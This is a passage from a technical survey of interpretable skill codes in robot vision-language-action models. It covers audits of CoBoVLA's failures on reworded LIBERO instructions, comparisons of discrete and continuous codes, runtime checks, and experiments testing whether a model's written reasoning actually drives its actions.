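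The codes also suggest adding sentences with "sideboard" to the step coder's training data. This repair would be easy to test, because the step coder learns from text alone and takes about five minutes to train on a laptop.

Some of the 181 mismatches may come from unclear instructions rather than the robot's errors. "Deliberately put the vessel on top of the cupboard" is a paraphrase of the instruction about the wine bottle, but CoBoVLA chose the bowl. In "gently put the vessel on top of the sideboard", "vessel" does mean the bowl, so a person in the same kitchen couldn't reliably tell which object was meant. Similarly, "the stove is still clear" is supposed to be a request to put the bowl on the stove, but CoBoVLA produced the code for turning the stove on. The expected code reflects the intended meaning, which the sentence may not convey.

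### The arithmetic of misunderstanding

Arora and colleagues sort the 772 failures into three groups. A failure with an unexpected step code counts as an understanding error. If the step code is right but the action codes resemble those of another task, it counts as a planning error, and everything else counts as an execution error. There were 461 understanding errors, 90 planning errors and 221 execution errors, so the share due to misunderstanding is

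$$\frac{461}{461+90+221}=\frac{461}{772}=59.7\%$$

This is the share of failures in which the code was unexpected, but some of those episodes would have failed even with the right code. To estimate how many, Arora and colleagues replaced the outcome of each of the 633 episodes with the outcome for the original wording, using the same task and starting position. The instruction affects the rest of the robot only through the codes, so this is equivalent to setting the expected code by hand, apart from random variation between runs. Overall success rose to 91.3 percent, or about 3,736 episodes. Correct codes would therefore have prevented about 416 failures on net, or 54 percent of the total.

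In far fewer failures, 181 or 23 percent of the total, the code shows which task the robot chose by mistake. In the other 280 understanding errors, the code is unfamiliar and doesn't show how the robot interpreted the instruction. At least 92 of these came from a single instruction, "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside". LIBERO counts this as one step, although it describes two actions, so the step coder may have split some of its paraphrases in two.

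The share of failures caused by misunderstanding also depends heavily on the test. LIBERO-Para changes only the wording, so wording causes many of the failures. With the original instructions, CoBoVLA failed in 43 of 500 episodes, none of them because of a misunderstanding.

### Failures with the expected codes

The division of the 311 failures with the expected step codes into planning and execution errors is less certain than the count of unexpected codes, because it depends on recognising the task from the sequence of action codes. This worked for 93.7 percent of the successful episodes with the original wording. If the method misread failed episodes at the same rate, about 20 of the 311 would look like planning errors only because the method misread them. The true number is probably higher, since a robot that misses an object and tries again produces a less typical sequence. Just over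 half of the 90 planning errors came from one task, putting the cream cheese in the bowl.

The 221 execution errors are the cases in which both levels of code looked right. The record might show the same approach, descent, grasp and lift whether the gripper closed beside the wine bottle or picked it up and dropped it on the way to the rack. An auditor would need the video or the robot's sensor readings to find out what happened.

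When a robot fails despite a correct code, the code rules out one explanation. LIBERO-Para includes 74 paraphrases that keep the object's name and replace the verb with a common synonym, as in "fire up the stove". CoBoVLA failed on 11 of them, a success rate of 85.1 percent. All 74 had produced the expected code, so something other than the synonyms must have caused the 11 failures, even though the success rate was 91.4 percent with the original wording.

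### Two tasks in one sentence

Arora and colleagues also gave CoBoVLA sentences that ask for two tasks, such as opening the cabinet's middle drawer and then putting the bowl on the stove. They tested 16 pairs of tasks, with ten starting positions each. The planner outputs a "done" code when it predicts that the current step is complete. After three "done" codes in a row, a scripted motion returns the arm to its starting pose and the second step begins.

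| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Both steps succeeded | 78 |
| Wrong step codes | 18 |
| First step not achieved | 11 |
| Done code before the first step was complete | 5 |
| First step undone during the second | 22 |
| Second step not achieved, first step intact | 26 |

Each failure belongs to the first category in the table that fits it. Misreading the sentence accounts for 18 of the 82 failures, or 22 percent, and 48 occurred during the second step. Correcting the codes would not have helped for most of them.

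In two of the pairs, the robot had to open the middle drawer and then move the bowl or the wine bottle. The step codes were right and the arm opened the drawer in all 20 episodes, but none succeeded. In 18 of them, the arm pushed the drawer shut on its way to the next object. When the second step was turning on the stove instead, eight out of ten episodes succeeded. The code for the second step specifies where the bowl should go, but not that the drawer has to stay open.

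CoBoVLA failed at another pair for a different reason. It never put the bowl on the plate and then the wine bottle on the rack, although the bowl was on the plate at the end of seven of the ten episodes. The robot had the right code but had not learned to place the bottle with the bowl already on the plate, because the bowl never starts there in the demonstrations for the rack.

The done code also does not guarantee that a step's goal has been met. It ended the first step in 156 episodes, but the goal of that step held in only 126 of them. In some of the other 30, the step coder had probably chosen the wrong first task, and the robot may have completed that task. Even so, an auditor should treat the done code as a prediction and check the scene to confirm it. The planner had also learned the done code from 80 recorded runs of the same 16 pairs, with different starting positions, so it had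 some preparation for this part of the test.

### Ten instructions with known answers

The audit was possible because LIBERO-Para has only ten underlying tasks, so a list of ten codes covers every correct answer. A household robot might need codes for thousands of tasks. More of the possible combinations would then be in use, so a misread instruction would be more likely to produce another task's valid code, and fewer errors would show up as unfamiliar codes.

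All the experiments took place in simulation, where the program can check exactly whether the bowl is on the plate. With a real robot, somebody has to determine whether an episode failed before anyone can look for the cause.

Arora and colleagues did not test the simpler system, which would match each paraphrase to the closest original instruction and might be just as easy to audit. If it chose correctly more than 84.5 percent of the time, it would beat CoBoVLA's step coder on this test. It would record English sentences, so the sideboard error would appear as "put the bowl on the plate" instead of 13 13 13 27 13 13. It would lose the warning that an unfamiliar code provides, unless it also recorded how close the match was. Without a test of that system, the audit is good evidence for keeping a discrete record of the chosen task, but weaker evidence for using learned codes as the record.

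### Auditing without reference codes

In everyday use, nobody supplies the expected code, but users know what they asked for. The robot could look up its step code in a list of names and display "put the bowl on the plate" before moving. A user who had asked for the sideboard would notice the mistake. If the robot had also stopped whenever its code was not on the list, it would have stopped in the 417 LIBERO-Para episodes with unfamiliar codes, preventing 280 failures but also 137 successes. If users had also caught all 181 wrong tasks, about 91 percent of the remaining episodes would have succeeded.

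For a task that is not on the list, an auditor could reword the instruction several times and compare the codes. If the codes differed, at least one would be wrong. Matching codes could still all be wrong, as they were for 32 of the 34 sentences with "sideboard", so the auditor would have to change the nouns as well as the verbs and the sentence structure.

CoBoVLA's decoder, which helped shape the step codes during training, turns six codes back into a sentence, so it could propose a description for an unfamiliar combination. The decoder learned only from text, so an auditor would still have to run the robot with that combination to check whether the description was true.

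None of these methods identifies the word responsible. Attribution methods might, because they estimate how much each part of the input influenced a decision. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) applies one to robots that follow directions through a building. In one failure, the robot was told to pass the stove while entering the dining room. The attribution indicated that the model had found the right landmark but given too little weight to the phrase about the action. The evidence is three selected cases. A similar method might single out "sideboard" if applied to CoBoVLA's step coder, and an auditor could check the result by changing that word and looking at the new code.

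### Checking whether the skill happened

A runtime check compares the skill an agent has declared with what happens while the agent acts, which requires a statement of what the skill should achieve. In *HoloAgent-0* (2026), a framework for robots that plan in language, each skill call includes the expected effect and the evidence that can confirm it. The part of the robot that carries out the skill then reports its progress, confidence and any failure, so the planner can retry or choose something else.

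*CommitFlow* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to keep a robot from moving on too early. For each stage of a task, a template lists physical conditions that must hold before certain actions can begin. During a handover between two arms, for example, the first arm holds the object until camera images and joint readings confirm that the second has grasped it. If a condition is missing, the system blocks only the actions that depend on it, makes a small correction to the movement and checks again. A condition that held earlier but no longer does counts as violated. If the template for CoBoVLA's two-step task included "the drawer is open", such a check could detect that the arm had pushed the drawer shut.

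With the whole system, the robot succeeded in 75.9 percent of trials on ten simulated tasks, which Zhao and colleagues report as a 22.7 percent improvement over the same policy without it. The checks and corrections together produced this gain. The monitor sometimes misidentifies the current stage (its average F1 was 89 percent), so the system also needs evidence that the physical conditions are met before it unlocks the next action. People have to write those conditions for each kind of task.

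A loosely worded check can miss an important error. *VLA^2* (2025) uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot has completed each subtask. For picking something up, the criterion in the prompt is whether the named object "or anything else" has left the surface. A robot told to pick up the bowl would therefore pass if it lifted the wine bottle instead.

A system can also check actions before the robot moves. The method in *Do What You Say* (2025) generates several candidate action sequences and uses a vision-language model to judge which one would lead to the outcome in the robot's written plan. Such checks take time, though. *Pre-VLA* (2026), which scores candidate actions and replaces the poor ones, increased the average time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. CoBoVLA's step codes are available as soon as it has processed the instruction, so comparing them with a list would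 add almost no delay.

Software agents can use similar checks. *SkillSentry* (2026) compares each of an agent's planned actions with the current step of its declared skill, and checks at the end that the agent has completed every required step. It is designed to fail open, so a fault in the checker does not stop the agent. That may be reasonable when people can undo the agent's work, but it would be riskier for a robot arm holding a glass.

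These checks would miss most of the errors in CoBoVLA's language stage. If the robot reads "sideboard", declares "put the bowl on the plate" and does that, the declared skill and the outcome agree. Finding the error requires comparing the skill with the instruction. The drawer that closed again is the opposite case, since the step codes matched the instruction and only checking the scene could have revealed the problem.

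### Diagnosing failures without skill codes

Most VLAs have no skill codes, so researchers have to infer why a robot failed from its behaviour. Kim and colleagues did this on LIBERO-Para by averaging the successful paths for each task and measuring how far each failed path was from that average. They used dynamic time warping, which allows for differences in speed between paths. If a failed path was farther from the average than any successful one, they counted it as a planning-level failure.

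This method needs successful runs for comparison and works only after the robot has failed. It also can't distinguish a misread instruction from a bad plan for the right task. A robot that reached for the correct bowl, knocked it over and followed it across the table might be classed with one that reached for the wrong object. CoBoVLA's record can separate some of these cases. Applying both methods to CoBoVLA's 772 failures would show how often they disagree, and so how much information the codes add.

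People can also examine the recordings. For *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), annotators replayed the logs and videos of every failed trial and labelled the earliest error that led to the failure. If a poor grasp caused the arm to drift off course, they labelled the grasp. *Mind2Act World* (2026) uses a similar rule with 21 labels, including one for episodes with too little evidence to identify the cause. CoBoVLA's scheme has no such label, so it counts every failure that the codes can't explain as an execution error.

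The first error isn't always the decisive one. For example, an estimated 45 CoBoVLA episodes would have failed even with the right code. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a counterfactual test to find the source of a navigation agent's failure, selecting the earliest error without which the agent would have succeeded. Skill codes make such a test easier because a researcher can change the code and leave everything else alone.

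Diagnoses of π0.5, a widely used VLA, vary with the task. In *APT* (2026), it failed all 20 trials that required several tasks in a row, and every failure was related to language. Twelve involved doing the wrong subtask or switching at the wrong time, and eight involved the wrong target. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures among several models tested on a small robot arm, but it still often had trouble with execution, such as unstable grasps and repeated movements. CoBoVLA's figures also vary with the task, with misunderstandings making up none of its failures on the original instructions, 22 percent on the two-step sentences and 59.7 percent on the paraphrases.

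Stopping a robot in time may not require a diagnosis. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the internal features of a VLA to produce a single number, the likelihood that the current attempt will fail. It works with several existing models and on tasks outside its training data. From this number alone, a person would know to intervene but not whether to reword the instruction or move the bowl. On a robot with skill codes, such a detector could be most useful for failures like CoBoVLA's 221 execution errors, where the codes show nothing wrong.

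## What discrete codes cost or gain in task performance

Skill codes make a robot's choices easier to read, but they may also make the robot worse at its tasks. A codebook of 20 entries can't express every way of closing a drawer, whereas a continuous vector, whose numbers can take any value, can represent small differences in speed and direction. To measure how this restriction affects performance, a researcher can train the same agent twice, once with a codebook and once with continuous vectors. LISA, LADS, CoBoVLA and LOKI all make some version of this comparison.

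### The same agent with and without a codebook

| Agent and test | Codebook | Continuous | Training runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, hardest BabyAI level | 47% | 51% | 1 |
| LISA, LOReL with numerical states | 66.7% | 60.0% | not stated |
| LADS, LOReL with numerical states | 68.3% | 47.7% | 3 |
| LADS, LOReL with images | 52.5% | 44.1% | 3 |
| LADS, the same with reworded instructions | 36.2% | 36.6% | 3 |
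| LADS, the same with composition instructions | 24.0% | 18.2% | 3 |
| LADS, Franka Kitchen with numerical states | 2.25 of 4 subtasks | 2.01 of 4 subtasks | 3 |
| CoBoVLA, 200 episodes from LIBERO-Para | 77% | 65.5% | 1 |
| CoBoVLA, 100 episodes with the original wording | 93% | 82% | 1 |

The version with a codebook did better in seven of the nine rows, but the strength of the evidence varies widely between rows. Garg and colleagues expected continuous vectors to do better because they give the skill predictor more skills to choose from. On BabyAI they did, by four points, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. A LISA agent with similar settings averaged 49.1 percent over three training runs, and using that figure would halve the gap. On LOReL, if the scores come from ten attempts at each of the six tasks, the codebook version led by four episodes out of 60.

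The largest gap is in LADS, whose discrete codes beat a continuous version by 20.6 points on LOReL with numerical states. Neither version uses language alignment in that setting (LADS sets its weight to zero), so they differ only in the kind of vector and how the predictor chooses it. The standard deviations over three runs were 4.5 and 6.7 points. With images, the continuous version trailed by 8.4 points, but this gap is less certain because its results varied by 7.2 points between runs, and on reworded instructions the two versions were level. Jiang and colleagues kept the other LADS settings for the continuous version, which might have done better with a different horizon.

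For CoBoVLA, Arora and colleagues gave a second planner the step code's six vectors from before the nearest-entry lookup. They compared the two planners episode by episode, and the differences are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002 on the paraphrases and 0.03 on the original wording). Each planner was trained only once, so these p-values account for variation between episodes but not between training runs.

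Paraphrasing the instructions lowered the discrete planner's score by 16 points and the continuous planner's by 16.5. The codebook therefore seems to have improved CoBoVLA overall without making it less sensitive to wording. One reason may be that Arora and colleagues trained the vectors on pairs of paraphrases, so different wordings of a task were close together before the lookup.

Zhu and colleagues measured LOKI's prediction error one time step ahead instead of its task success. One version of the low-level policy received only the number of the current skill, and another received a continuous vector for the segment. They write that the continuous version had the lower error because its vectors contain more detail, but their table shows the opposite. The average error is 6.94 with skill numbers and 7.76 with vectors, and skill numbers also have the lower error on each of the three tasks.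 Either the sentence or the table must be wrong. Both averages are smaller than their spreads (15.3 and 9.7), so these figures couldn't establish which version is more accurate anyway.

A policy that used no skills and received only the task label had an error of 2.09, far lower than that of either version of LOKI. Zhu and colleagues claim high success rates in their abstract and conclusion, but they report no success rate for any task. Prediction error can't replace success rate as a measure, because small errors may add up until the arm reaches a position that doesn't appear in any demonstration.

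### Why a fixed list can help

The gripper paths from LADS showed that a continuous version can average two valid plans. A further experiment suggests that avoiding this accounts for much of the codebook's advantage. Jiang and colleagues kept the codebook but made the predictor output a vector, which the agent replaced with the nearest codebook entry. Success on LOReL with images fell from 52.5 to 43.7 percent, about the same as with no codebook. The benefit seems to depend on a predictor that can give high probability to each of two separate codes. A continuous predictor built to represent several separate options might get the same benefit while keeping its finer control, but Jiang and colleagues did not test one.

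Averaging should do the most harm where demonstrators solve the same task in different ways. LOReL's random movements include many routes to a closed drawer. BabyAI's bot is probably more consistent, and BabyAI is the only test bed where continuous vectors outperformed discrete codes. On LOReL with images, LISA scored 40 percent, against 15 percent for a model without codes. Garg and colleagues offer a similar explanation for this gap, suggesting that separate codes can capture separate ways of doing a task, while a single network may overfit to the mixture.

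Quantization can also correct small errors, because an output that is slightly off usually still selects the right codebook entry. Arora and colleagues argue that this is why each part of CoBoVLA can be small. The whole system has 250 million parameters and takes 17 milliseconds per control step on a laptop.

The lookup instead enlarges an error that crosses the border between two entries to the full distance between their codes. When given the word "sideboard", CoBoVLA produced the code for the plate, and the planner's input did not show that the cabinet had been a close alternative. A continuous vector partway between the two might have given the planner some chance to recover.

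### When demonstrations are scarce

An agent with skill codes also makes decisions at two levels, so comparing it with a model that has no skills shows when the whole design helps but doesn't isolate the effect of the codes. Garg and colleagues trained LISA and a flat transformer of about the same size on three BabyAI levels. With 1,000 demonstrations, LISA averaged 51.6 percent across the three and the flat model 45.4 percent. LISA's lead shrank to 0.8 points with 10,000 demonstrations, and with 100,000 the flat model led by 0.7 points. They explain that a larger set of demonstrations contains more combinations of subtasks, so the flat model has less need to assemble new ones from parts.

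In *Unifying What and How*, Lee, Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern on LIBERO. Their agent, USR, learns a codebook from a large set of robot recordings and then trains a small policy on a few demonstrations of new tasks. The table gives average success over three groups of LIBERO tasks. QueST also uses discrete skills, while Diffusion Policy maps observations directly to actions.

| Agent | 50 demonstrations | 10 | 5 |
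|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 88.7% | 68.0% | 52.7% |
| USR with the instruction in place of skills | 84.0% | 37.3% | 16.0% |
| QueST | 82.7% | 54.7% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 80.7% | 52.0% | 37.3% |

USR's skills made a large difference with five demonstrations but little difference with 50. However, they also contained knowledge from the earlier recordings, which a policy conditioned only on the instruction lacks. Lee and colleagues would have needed a version with continuous skills learned from the same recordings to separate the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of discreteness. QueST also had skills from earlier training, but with five demonstrations it did worse than Diffusion Policy, which was trained from scratch.

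### LISA in other hands

Other researchers have struggled to repeat LISA's results. On LOReL with numerical states, Garg and colleagues report a success rate of 66.7 percent, but Jiang and colleagues got 38.6 percent after repairing part of the published code. Both tests used the six standard tasks in their original wording and averaged over three trained models, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 3.9 points, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap.

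The flat transformer's score fell less than LISA's, from 33.3 percent in Garg and colleagues' original paper to 27.8 percent (standard deviation 11.5) in Jiang and colleagues' rerun. LISA's lead over the flat model therefore shrank from 33 points to 11. For LOReL with images, Jiang and colleagues copied LISA's 40 percent from the original paper, so their table does not independently confirm that figure.

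In Franka Kitchen with numerical states, LISA completed an average of 0.71 of the four subtasks, compared with 1.39 for the flat model. With images, LISA did worse than the flat model on instructions from the training data (0.93 against 1.32) but slightly better on new combinations (1.29 against 1.07). Jiang and colleagues suspected that LISA's low-level policy needed more history when it worked from images, so they replaced it with the one from LADS, but the results did not improve. They conclude that end-to-end training is the cause of LISA's weak results, although the experiment rules out only one other explanation. LADS completed 2.25 subtasks with numerical states, which shows that an agent with codes can work well in the same kitchen.

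Lee and colleagues report that LISA succeeded in 0 percent of episodes on LIBERO and that its codebook collapsed. LISA also scored zero in all nine tests on new tasks, which covered three groups of tasks with three amounts of data each. Lee and colleagues froze LISA's skill module after the first stage of training, so a collapsed codebook would have spoiled every later test, and the nine failures aren't independent. The zeros are good evidence that LISA's training breaks down on large, varied data, but little evidence of how well LISA would perform there if its training worked.

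Performance also depends on how a method forms its discrete codes. When Garg and colleagues replaced LISA's learned codes with clusters of the combined instruction and state vectors, success on the hardest BabyAI level fell from 49.1 to 20.2 percent. When Jiang and colleagues used clusters of states as codes in Franka Kitchen, the agent completed 0.66 subtasks, less than a third as many as LADS with the same number of codes.

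### Language alignment in LADS

With images, LADS depends far more on its language alignment than on its codebook. The four combinations on LOReL are:

| LADS on LOReL with images | Codebook | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| With language alignment | 52.5% | 44.1% |
| Without language alignment | 6.2% | 17.4% |

The codebook adds 8.4 points when the alignment is present. Removing the alignment lowers performance by 46 points with a codebook and by 27 without one. The 17.4 percent figure has a standard deviation of 24.1, so one of the three runs probably did far better than the others.

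Without alignment, LADS succeeds 6.2 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The random policy in Liang and colleagues' baselines would average at least 13.5 percent over the six tasks, counting only its successes at closing the drawer, turning the faucet left and moving the white mug down. LADS must have learned something that keeps the arm from moving usefully. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the codes overfit to the poor demonstrations when nothing ties the codes to the subtasks.

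The alignment hardly matters with numerical states. In Franka Kitchen, removing it lowered the score only from 2.25 to 2.15 subtasks, and on LOReL the best settings omit it. One possible reason is that the state already lists the positions of the drawer and mugs as separate numbers, while an agent that works from images must learn which parts of the image matter. Anyone building a robot with cameras would have to plan for performance that depends more on the alignment.

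### Collapse, horizon and codebook size

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, attribute codebook collapse to the straight-through estimator, which gives the same gradient to every raw vector that selects the same entry, wherever those vectors lie. Their agent uses a method known as the rotation trick. It writes the chosen entry $q$ as a rotated and rescaled copy of the raw vector $e$:

$$\tilde q=\frac{\lVert q\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert}\,R\,e$$

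The matrix $R$ rotates $e$ to point along $q$. The result $\tilde q$ equals $q$, so the lookup returns the same entry as before. But training treats the rotation and the scale as constants and passes the gradient through them to $e$, so the gradient now depends on where $e$ lies.

Suppose the raw vectors (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3) both select the codebook entry (1, 0), and the error would fall if the entry's first number were smaller. The straight-through estimator gives both vectors the gradient (1, 0), so they move in parallel. The rotation trick gives them gradients of about (1.10, 0.41) and (1.10, −0.41), so a step against the gradient also brings them closer together. If the error would fall with a larger first number, the step pushes them apart, and one of them may eventually cross into the region of an unused entry. Li and colleagues argue that this keeps more of the codebook in use.

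A developer can't rely on success rates to notice a collapse, in which the agent stops using most of its skill codes. LISA's codes collapsed when Garg and colleagues gave it a simpler skill predictor, yet success on the hardest BabyAI level was 46 percent, compared with 47 percent for the normal predictor. The low-level policy apparently managed without most of the codes, but a person reading them would have learned much less. Developers who want readable codes have to check how often the agent uses each one.

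The horizon and codebook size affect performance less than collapse does, as long as neither is extreme. In LISA's single-run tests, a horizon of five steps worked best, although Garg and colleagues used ten for their main results. Jiang and colleagues tried horizons from 3 to 40 steps in LADS and found that intermediate ones worked best. When the horizon is very short, the codes represent fragments of noisy movement. When it is very long, the low-level policy has to learn too much under each code.

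They also varied the codebook from 5 to 40 entries and settled on 20. Smaller codebooks could not cover all the subtasks and the different ways of doing them. Going from 20 to 40 entries made little difference on LOReL and lowered the score in Franka Kitchen. In both studies, the researchers judged the settings by task success and did not test which horizon or codebook size people can read most easily.

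### Fine control and readable codes

A short list of codes is easy to learn but describes movements coarsely, and a list long enough to describe them precisely would be hard for a person to remember. Residual quantization eases this conflict by using several short lists, called codebooks. The agent picks the nearest entry from the first codebook, subtracts it from the raw vector, and describes the remainder with an entry from the second. If the raw vector is (0.8, 0.3) and the first entry is (1, 0), the remainder is (−0.2, 0.3). Adding (−0.25, 0.25) from the second codebook to the first entry gives (0.75, 0.25), which reduces the distance to the raw vector from 0.36 to 0.07.

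With $K$ entries at each of $D$ levels, there are $K^D$ combinations. CoBoVLA's action codes have two levels of 32 entries each, which give 1,024 combinations. A reader can keep the record manageable by learning the 32 rough movements and ignoring the corrections. But a small correction may determine whether the gripper closes around a wine bottle or beside it, and so whether the task succeeds.

STAR also uses residual codes, and its predictor chooses them from rough to fine, so that each correction depends on the movement it corrects. Because some precision is still lost, Li and colleagues add a continuous adjustment to the action:

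$$\hat a_t=\psi(\hat z)+\zeta(g_t)$$

Here $\psi(\hat z)$ is the action that the codes specify, and $\zeta(g_t)$ is the adjustment. The agent computes $g_t$ from the images, the robot's own state and the instruction. The instruction can therefore affect the movement without passing through the codes, so two instructions with the same codes may lead to different actions. The adjustment makes STAR more precise, but it removes the guarantee, which LISA, LADS and CoBoVLA have by design, that the instruction affects actions only through the codes. Li and colleagues report an improvement of around 12 percent over earlier methods on LIBERO and on real-world tasks. They compare whole systems, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the adjustment.

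QueST, the agent with discrete skills in Lee and colleagues' comparison, learns its codes from action sequences alone. These codes can reproduce movements accurately, but they don't identify the object the robot is moving towards, so a person can't get that information by reading them. Lee and colleagues attribute QueST's poor results with few demonstrations to this missing information, because its policy has to learn which movement suits each scene from those demonstrations.

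### CoBoVLA among the strongest LIBERO results

In Arora and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the best robot models succeed in 96 to 98 percent of episodes on LIBERO's original instructions. The table shows some of the results for the LIBERO-Goal tasks and their paraphrases.

| System | Parameters | Original wording | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBoVLA | 0.25 billion | 91.4% | 81.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 billion | 98.8% | 76.0% |
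| ParaVLA | 0.33 billion | 92.0% | 72.5% |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.5 billion | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 billion | 98.2% | 46.3% |

CoBoVLA scores about seven points below the leaders on the originally worded instructions and five points above the next system on the paraphrases. Arora and colleagues call its 81.1 percent the highest reported result on LIBERO-Para, though *IndustrialVLA-Bench* lists a provisional 82 percent for another model. Arora's team ran each paraphrase once, while the other results average five runs.

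Differences in test procedure can change a score by more than five points. SmolVLA, a small VLA, scored 92 percent on 100 standard episodes in ParaVLA's tests and 83 percent on the same starting positions in Arora and colleagues' tests. Some copies of LIBERO also include reworded instructions for five of the ten tasks. With the reworded instructions, SmolVLA's successes on those tasks fell from 37 to 11 out of 50, and CoBoVLA's fell from 46 to 28.

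The comparison with SmolVLA is more reliable because both models were tested under the same procedure. On the original wording, CoBoVLA succeeded in 91.4 percent of 500 episodes and SmolVLA in 82.8 percent. Some of CoBoVLA's training data came from the same starting positions as the test, but with those positions excluded, CoBoVLA still led, 90.3 percent to 84.0 percent.

CoBoVLA had also learned from thousands of paraphrases, so Arora and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA on the same sentences. SmolVLA's score rose from 8 to 36.5 percent on the 200 LIBERO-Para episodes but fell from 83 to 67 percent on the original wording. In the experiment on discreteness, CoBoVLA scored 77 percent on the same 200 episodes with a codebook and 65.5 percent with continuous vectors. The codebook accounts for 11.5 points of CoBoVLA's 40.5-point lead over the fine-tuned SmolVLA. The remaining 29 points must come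 from other differences between the two systems, such as keeping the words away from the part that moves the arm. ParaVLA also separates the task's meaning from the visual features, but without skill codes, and it reached 72.5 percent after training only on the original instructions.

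## Skills stated in words or program text

With LISA, LADS and CoBoVLA, people have to work out what a code such as 14 stands for. Other agents write their next subtask in words, or write or select a program, and anyone can read the result straight away. But the words or program are a guide to the robot's behaviour only if they determine what the robot does.

### From an instruction to a written subtask

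*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes two systems that write subtasks. Hi Robot uses a vision-language model to break a task into steps, and a separate low-level policy carries them out. π0.5 uses one network to write a subtask and then produce a short series of actions based on it, updating the subtask less often than the actions.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. In embodied chain-of-thought, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, a robot model describes the scene and its plan in text before it acts.

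DeepThinkVLA writes a text before it acts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from the start of the LIBERO-Goal task "turn on the stove". The text gives the stove's position on the table, notes that the arm is close to it, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." The model then outputs ten actions, each with seven numbers for the arm's movement, its rotation and the gripper. After those ten steps, it receives new images and writes a new text.

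A reader can see which object the model has picked out and what it plans to do with it, but not how the network turns that plan into motor commands. The reader also can't tell how much the plan affects the actions, because the part that produces them also receives the images and the original instruction. There is also a lot to read, since an episode lasts up to 300 steps and can produce 30 texts of about 50 words each. CoBoVLA's step code for the same task is six numbers, fixed before the arm moves.

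### Changing the text

Trinh and colleagues swapped object names to test whether DeepThinkVLA's text determines its actions. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made the swap in the instruction, the written reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks under each condition.

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
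|---|---|---|
| Original | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Original | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The model's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes for the original instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the reasoning. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with gains of 10 to 87 points across all ten tasks. This is good evidence that the text affects what the arm does. But before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, and it fell 38 points short.

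The 47.8 points combine two effects, since the experiment removed misleading text and supplied correct text at the same time. Trinh and colleagues point out that a run with no reasoning would separate them. Such a run might do better than expected, because the swap changes only the object names. "Turn on the cream cheese box" still contains "turn on", and the stove is the only thing in this kitchen the robot can turn on.

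The second row matters most to someone watching the robot. The text named the wrong objects at every step, yet the arm completed the right task in three out of four episodes. In those episodes, an observer relying on the text would have expected the wrong outcome.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link in the same model. They kept the instruction unchanged and replaced the reasoning in various ways over the same 100 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with different lighting and textures and extra objects.

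| Reasoning given to the model | Success | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Wrong about whether the robot holds the object | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong object | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong positions | 88% | 24.2% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of these success rates differs from the first by more than chance could explain, although 100 episodes can't rule out an effect of up to about ten points. The text changed the gripper commands in about a fifth of cases, but its meaning made little difference. Telling the model to do the opposite changed fewer gripper commands than gibberish did.

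Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's text with the robot's finger movements in ordinary runs. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved the right way during the next ten steps in 9.0 percent of cases, the wrong way in 14.9 percent, and by less than two millimetres in the other 76.1 percent. Some of the cases with little movement are probably harmless, since the arm may still be approaching the object when the model writes "grasp", or the fingers may already be closed around it. Movements in the wrong direction are harder to dismiss. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the fingers closed almost three times as often as they opened.

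More accurate reasoning didn't make the robot succeed more often either. Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether partly written reasoning would turn out to be correct, and used its predictions to guide word choice. According to an AI judge, the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69 to 90 percent, but the success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9 to 78.3 percent.

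The two studies conflict less than they seem to. LIBERO-Goal's tasks share one scene, so when Trinh and colleagues swapped the objects in the instruction, only the reasoning still identified the right ones. In Karnik and colleagues' runs, the model could rely on a correct instruction. Earlier tests by Trinh and colleagues fit this explanation. When the instruction was correct, swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three groups of LIBERO tasks. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text therefore seems to matter most when the other inputs leave the goal unclear.

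A correct written plan may not predict what a robot will do, even when the model uses the plan to generate its actions. *Do What You Say* selects actions by comparing their predicted outcomes with the written plan. The base model's plans were correct on all the familiar tasks, and most of its failures came from actions that did not carry out the plan. When the model had to combine familiar skills in new ways, choosing among ten candidate action sequences instead of taking the first raised success by 15 percent.

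### Text that agrees with the action but doesn't cause it

Self-driving models that write reasoning and then output a path for the car show most clearly that agreement between text and action can mislead. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models in a driving simulator. They first checked whether the car did what the text said, such as slowing down when the text called for braking, then replaced the text and measured what changed. As a control, they put each model's own text through the same replacement procedure and found no change.

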